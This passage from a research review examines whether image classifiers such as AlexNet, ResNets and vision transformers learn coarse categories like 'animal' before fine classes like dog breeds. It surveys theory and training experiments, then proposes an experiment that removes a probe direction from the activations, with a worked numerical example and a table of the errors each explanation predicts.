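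Yet the network learned to ignore all the levels at the same training-set size. With too few examples it ignored none of them, and with enough it ignored them all, each starting at its own layer. Training-set size isn't the same as training time, but this is still a striking contrast with the four-item network, which learns in order over training but has no order across its layers.

The hierarchy in the random hierarchy model describes the parts of one input, as eyes are part of a face, not groups of classes, so it doesn't explain why "animal" would become readable before "Pembroke". Because the rules are random, no two classes are designed to be more alike than any others, and any group of classes is a random group. Such groups should become readable together with the exact classes. If the hierarchy were extended upwards, so that "animal" produced breeds and each breed produced its parts,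 a network that retraced the steps from the bottom would reach the breed before "animal". The model supports the idea that depth removes noise, but the distances between classes still have to explain why broad categories become readable first.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such data from roughly the number of examples the experiments had suggested. The proof requires that the final label correlates with the low-level parts, so an early layer can learn something useful before the later ones have learned anything. It also assumes that the network's layout matches the hierarchy and that the layers are trained one at a time, whereas ordinary training changes them all at once. The other half of the original conjecture, that shallow networks need vastly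 more examples, remains unproved.

### Labels that build on other labels

A theory of coarse and fine labels would need a hierarchy of labels rather than parts. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, comes closest. He assumes that each label is the sign of a low-degree polynomial, either of the input or of simpler labels. A label such as "curved line" might come early, "leaf" or "rectangle" later, and "car" could build on "wheel" and "window". He proves that a residual network trained layer by layer can learn all the labels efficiently without information about which labels build on which.

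The theory allows a network to work out "animal" first and "Pembroke" from it, but it also allows the reverse. "Dog" could be one of the simpler labels, which the network combines with short legs and a short tail to get "Pembroke". Or the breeds could be the simpler labels, and a picture would count as an animal if at least one of the 398 animal labels applied. The network could check this by adding up those labels and comparing the sum with a threshold, which requires only a polynomial of the lowest useful degree.

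The proof also assumes that every training picture has all the labels that apply to it. Daniely notes that a picture that is both "dog" and "animal" usually has only one of its labels. He leaves that case, which is the normal one for ImageNet classifiers, to future work.

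## Changing the training labels or the activations

A readout can find "animal" in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it and identifies "Pembroke" from other information in the same layer. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, found that erasing part-of-speech information from the language model BERT did little damage to its word predictions up to layer 8 and the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best at earlier layers.

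To find out what information a network uses, researchers have to change something and measure the effect. Changing the training labels shows whether learning broad categories first helps a network, or whether it can learn one level without the other. Removing the information about "animal" from a trained classifier's activations and counting its mistakes tests more directly whether later layers depend on that information.

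### Coarse targets in AlexNet's early layers

Alsallakh and colleagues built the coarse-first order into AlexNet. They attached a branch to each convolutional layer. Each branch sorted pictures into groups and sent an error signal back into its layer. The first layer's branch used only three broad groups, and later branches used more. For each layer, they chose the groups that the layer's features already separated best. They removed the branches after training, so the finished network was no larger than an ordinary AlexNet.

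Top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, fell from 42.6% to 34.33%. Top-5 error, the share for which the right class isn't among the five highest-scoring, fell from 19.6% to 13.02%. Training was also fast, with top-5 error down to 24.6% after four epochs.

The branches also gave the early layers an error signal from close by. In a deep network without shortcuts, the signal from the output can become very weak by the time it reaches the first layers (the vanishing gradient problem). Alsallakh and colleagues mention this benefit, and add that a network with several objectives is less likely to overfit, but they credit the whole improvement to the hierarchy. Stevens points out that if most of the improvement came from stronger gradients, ResNets would not benefit, because their shortcuts already deal with the problem.

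Extra error signals don't require coarse labels. *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (2022) gives the usual training objective for a network with classifiers at K depths:

L = CE(c_K(x), y) + α·Σ CE(c_i(x), y)

Here c_K is the final classifier, the sum runs over the earlier classifiers c_i, and α sets their weight. CE is the cross-entropy, which is high when a classifier gives the right label a low probability. The label y is the exact class at every depth. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) added one such earlier classifier to AlexNet-style networks and chose its position by measuring gradients in a short trial run.

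Replacing y in the sum with a coarse group gives the hierarchy-aware AlexNet, and replacing it with a random group of the same size gives the control that Alsallakh and colleagues didn't run. If random groups lowered the error as much, the improvement would not come from the hierarchy. But random groups are harder to learn, so they could also fail because the first layer can't make progress on them. Another run with exact classes in every branch would show whether coarse labels are better than exact ones at the same depth.

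Even if the real groups gave clearly better results, that would only show that early layers learn well from coarse targets. An ordinary AlexNet is never trained on such targets and might arrive at the exact classes in another way.

Later attempts to train with a hierarchy have had mixed results. Stevens concludes that hierarchical objectives "never outperform regular objectives", but lists an exception that reached 79.1% on ImageNet, compared with 77.6% for ordinary training. That method made distances between pictures match distances in the hierarchy, but it didn't give early layers coarser targets, so it can't settle the question about AlexNet.

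### Coarse targets without a backward signal

Forward-forward networks, like the one Tang and colleagues trained, allow a fairer comparison. No error signal passes between their layers, so vanishing gradients can't explain why one set of labels works better than another. In *HCL-FF*, Yao, Chen and Kuo (2026) trained a 17-layer network of this kind.

Each layer has a separate set of filters for every class, and the average activation of a set is the score g for that class. In the ordinary version, every layer learns to give the right exact class the highest score. In the coarse-to-fine version, a layer first averages the scores of all the classes in a group G:

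ĝ = (1 / |G|)·Σ gᵢ

The network learns to give the right group of classes the highest average. Early layers have a few large groups, later layers have more, smaller groups, and the last layer has the exact classes. To choose the groups, Yao and colleagues trained a network without a hierarchy and clustered the classes by their classifier weights.

| Targets | Contrastive objective | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
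|---|---|---|---|
| Exact classes at every layer | No | 88.80% | 54.65% |
| Coarse to fine | No | 88.20% | 61.61% |
| Exact classes at every layer | Yes | 91.05% | 63.77% |
| Coarse to fine | Yes | 91.83% | 70.76% |

The contrastive objective pulls pictures of the same exact class together in every layer, so even the first layer learns from exact classes in the last row. The first two rows are therefore the cleaner comparison. Between them, coarse targets added 7 points on CIFAR-100 and subtracted 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues take this to mean that coarse targets help more when there are many classes.

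They also compared the full coarse-to-fine network, layer by layer, with two earlier forward-forward networks trained to predict the exact class from the start. In layers 0 to 4, the coarse-to-fine network was better at classifying the broadest groups and worse at classifying the exact classes. But its training imposed this order, so the result doesn't show that a network would develop it without such training. The two older networks also lacked the contrastive objective.

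Yao and colleagues also did not include a random-group control. They tried three hierarchies that all put related classes together, and got 71.01% with WordNet, 70.76% with their own clusters and 69.59% with groups based on the similarity of class names. A random hierarchy would show whether related groups matter or whether early layers just need a task with fewer possible answers.

Accuracy can also fall when coarse targets continue too deep into the network. On CIFAR-100, it dropped to 68.40% when only the last few layers received finer targets. An ordinary ResNet-20, widened to about the same number of parameters and trained without coarse targets, reached 76.72%. It may do well without an imposed order because its early layers receive error signals from the output and aren't trained on a classification task of their own.

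### Training without the exact classes

Training a network without the exact class labels tests whether it needs fine labels to learn fine distinctions. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs of dissimilar classes, such as airplane and dog or cat and ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels.

Labels that put cats and ships in the same group don't train the network to separate them. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) shows this for a network that has an output for every exact class but learns only from each group's total probability. The loss is −log P, where P is the total probability of the correct group. Its slope with respect to the probability of each class in that group is −1/P. Because this slope is the same for every class in the group, the loss separates only classes from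 different groups.

By the usual measures, neural collapse occurred in the last layer. But two small clusters remained inside each merged class, one for each original class. Yang and colleagues found these clusters without labels and used them to train a linear probe. The probe identified the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy on test pictures, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten.

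When classes were merged in arbitrary pairs, the clusters for the original classes also formed earlier in training than those for the merged ones. This makes sense, because the only evidence for the label "cat or ship" in a picture is a cat or a ship, so the network has to recognise each separately.

When Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar classes, some of the original classes overlapped in a two-dimensional plot of the last layer. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs were mixed with lobsters. The original classes separated much better when the 20 groups were random. These results come from plots without a score, but they agree with Nguyen and Kornblith's measurements on ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues saw the hidden clusters in CIFAR-10 with ResNets and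 DenseNets but not with VGG.

Fine distinctions can therefore develop without fine labels if the classes look different enough. Pembroke and Cardigan corgis probably look too similar, and a network trained only to recognise corgis could rely on features that both breeds share. An ordinary classifier also has to learn features that distinguish them, but we can't infer from this whether it identifies "corgi" first.

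In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner trained hundreds of networks from scratch on ImageNet pictures sorted into only 2 to 64 broad categories. To make the categories, they found the directions along which the pictures' activations in a trained network vary most, then split the pictures in half along each one. Each split doubles the number of categories, so three splits give eight.

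They then compared the networks with brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out. For each system, they measured how different every pair of pictures or objects was, then calculated how well these measurements agreed between systems. Networks trained on as few as eight categories agreed with high-level visual areas of the brain at least as well as a 1,000-class network did. These networks agreed with human judgements clearly better than the 1,000-class network did, and did so for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object.

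The choice of categories mattered. Networks trained on categories based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, agreed with those brain areas less than an untrained network did. This control only partly substitutes for training on random groups of classes, because a network can learn to sort images by brightness without recognising any objects. Training on eight handmade categories, based on whether something is natural or artificial, large or small, and found indoors or outdoors, matched the brain data about as well as training on 1,000 classes. This result is useful because the remaining categories came from networks such as AlexNet and CLIP, which had already learned from much more detailed labels or captions.

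So a network can learn broad categories such as "animal" without being trained to name exact classes such as breeds. The human judgements may favour coarse training, though, because they strongly separate animals, food and vehicles. Mehta and Bonner didn't test whether their networks could tell breeds apart, and they write that fine-grained recognition "clearly requires learning beyond" a handful of broad distinctions. They also used only the best-matching layer of each network, so their results don't show whether broad categories appear in earlier layers than exact classes.

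### Removing the "animal" direction

Training experiments produce new networks, and what helps a new network may not be what an ordinary classifier does. A more direct test deletes "animal" from one layer of a finished classifier:

1. Train a linear probe for "animal or artifact" on the layer's activations. Its weight vector w points from artifacts towards animals. Dividing w by its length gives the direction ŵ.
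2. For each test picture, remove the part of the activation h that lies along this direction: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)·ŵ.
3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and record the network's answer.
4. Count mistakes within groups, such as Cardigan for Pembroke, separately from mistakes across groups, such as fire engine for Pembroke.
5. Repeat the procedure with other directions for comparison.

Suppose each picture's activation has two numbers, with h = (3, 1) and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·ŵ = 2.6, and h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08). The new activation has no component along ŵ, and its component perpendicular to ŵ is unchanged.

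This formula sets the animal component to zero, which may not be neutral if both animals and artifacts normally have positive values. The alternative is to set it to its average over all pictures. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the two choices by switching off filters in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and setting filters to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Reporting results for both choices would be sensible.

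Removing one direction may also not be enough to erase the concept. If a newly trained probe can still detect animals in h′, later layers might be able to as well. An older erasure method that *LEACE* tested on BERT needed 20 rounds and removed hundreds of dimensions, and a classifier could still partly recover the parts of speech. Removing so many dimensions also makes it hard to attribute any damage to the loss of the concept itself.

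In a vision transformer, the researcher should remove the direction from the image tokens as well as the class token, because attention could otherwise copy the information back. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) reports that removing directions from only one kind of token in a vision-language model had less effect than removing them from all tokens, and suggests this copying as the reason.

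Removing a random direction is a weak control for removing the animal direction. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of an activation's squared length. The animal direction probably carries much more, so removing it could do more damage just because it changes the activation more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), which removes directions from text embeddings, adds a stricter control by also removing directions learned from shuffled labels. For images, the closest equivalent is to remove the direction of a probe trained on random groups of classes.

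### The errors each explanation predicts

Even an unmodified classifier makes most of its mistakes within groups, so the useful measurement is how much the number of mistakes within groups and between groups changes after the removal.

It is better to check whether the correct class scores highest among the animal classes than to count within-group mistakes, because a Pembroke that the network now classifies as a fire engine can't also be counted as a Cardigan. For the two corgi classes, the check is whether "Pembroke" still scores above "Cardigan" on that image.

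| Explanation | Mistakes across groups | Choosing the right class within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers use "animal" to find the breed | Increase | Gets worse |
| All distinctions sharpen together | Increase | Stays about the same |
| The probe detects something that accompanies animals, such as grass | Little change, or an increase mainly in pictures that contain it | Little change, or worse mainly in pictures that contain it |

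If the network uses "animal" to identify the breed, later layers might respond to ear shape or tail length only when "animal" is present. Removing "animal" would then stop that response, and the network would confuse Pembrokes with Cardigans more often.

The two-level noise model predicts the second row. At the model's lowest noise level, removing the coordinate that separates corgis from vehicles cuts accuracy on the four classes from 98% to 49% but doesn't affect the choice between the two corgis. In a real network, errors between groups would probably increase less, since other directions also help separate animals from artifacts.

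If the probe detects grass but the classifier doesn't use it, removing the direction should do no more damage than the controls. If the classifier does use grass, the damage should be mostly to its classification of pictures with lawns.

A drop in breed accuracy supports the first explanation only if the removal leaves the breed information intact. Retraining a breed probe on the same layer after the removal can check this. If the probe works as well as before but the network's final choice of breed gets worse, later layers must have depended on the removed component. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) gives some reason to expect little overlap between that component and the breed information. It found that the difference between a general concept such as "mammal" and a narrower one such as "dog" was almost perpendicular to the general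 concept, with an average cosine of about 0.

The test can also fail to detect that later layers use the coarse category. A network might use "animal" only to rule out artifacts and then separate the breeds by other means, which would still produce the second row of the table.

### A similar experiment on depth

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) uses a similar method to study distance in photographs. Sanghavi trained linear probes on the activations of ViT-B/16, a network trained only to classify images, to estimate how far away each patch was. The best probe had an average error of 0.875 metres. Sanghavi then removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured the error again, using ten random directions for comparison.

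Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Sanghavi reports that removing random directions changed the error by less than 1%. The listed errors are consistent with this at layers 5, 8 and 12, but they imply an increase of about 9% at layer 0, before the first block, and 2% at layer 6.

The large increase is in the probe's error, not the classifier's, so it is less informative than it looks. A linear probe predicts w·h + b. After the removal, w·h′ is zero, so the probe predicts the same distance b for every patch. Its error has to rise whether or not the network uses depth, and the size of the increase depends partly on how far b is from a typical distance. Sanghavi acknowledges this circularity and writes that a fully causal claim would require measuring the effect on the classification scores, which for "animal" means counting the classifier's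 mistakes.

A second experiment in the same study replaced the depth component with one from another picture instead of deleting it. Probes on later layers measured how much of the change remained. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly works out depth again at each layer. But the probes at different layers read different directions, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of probe.

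If a classifier recomputes "animal" in later layers, removing it from a single layer could have little effect even though the network needs it. The researcher should therefore also try removing it from that layer and every later one. It would also be useful to replace the animal component of a corgi image's activations with that of a fire engine image. This tests whether the network can be pushed towards artifact classes, and keeps the component within its normal range.

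### No published test on coarse categories

No published study seems to have removed a coarse category such as "animal" from an image classifier and then compared its mistakes within and across groups. Work that deletes single neurons or sparse features might contain related evidence.

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) did something similar for exact classes. It took a class's row in the output matrix of ViT-B/32, found the attention components most closely aligned with it, and weakened their contribution. The network could no longer recognise that class but still recognised the others. Most of these components were in the final layers, where a classifier needs separate evidence for each class anyway. Repeating the experiment with the average of the rows for all 398 animal classes would be a simple way to test a coarse category, though a middle layer might represent "animal" in a different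 direction.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) looked for the set of internal connections that supports each class in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The sets for Pembroke and Cardigan corgis shared many more connections with each other than with the sets for a revolver or a tench, which is a fish. This suggests that whatever the two corgis share is narrower than "animal". It could be a stage that recognises dogs, or just features for fur and pointed ears. Cutting the shared connections would help to distinguish these possibilities, by showing whether the network then confuses the two breeds or mistakes both for something else.
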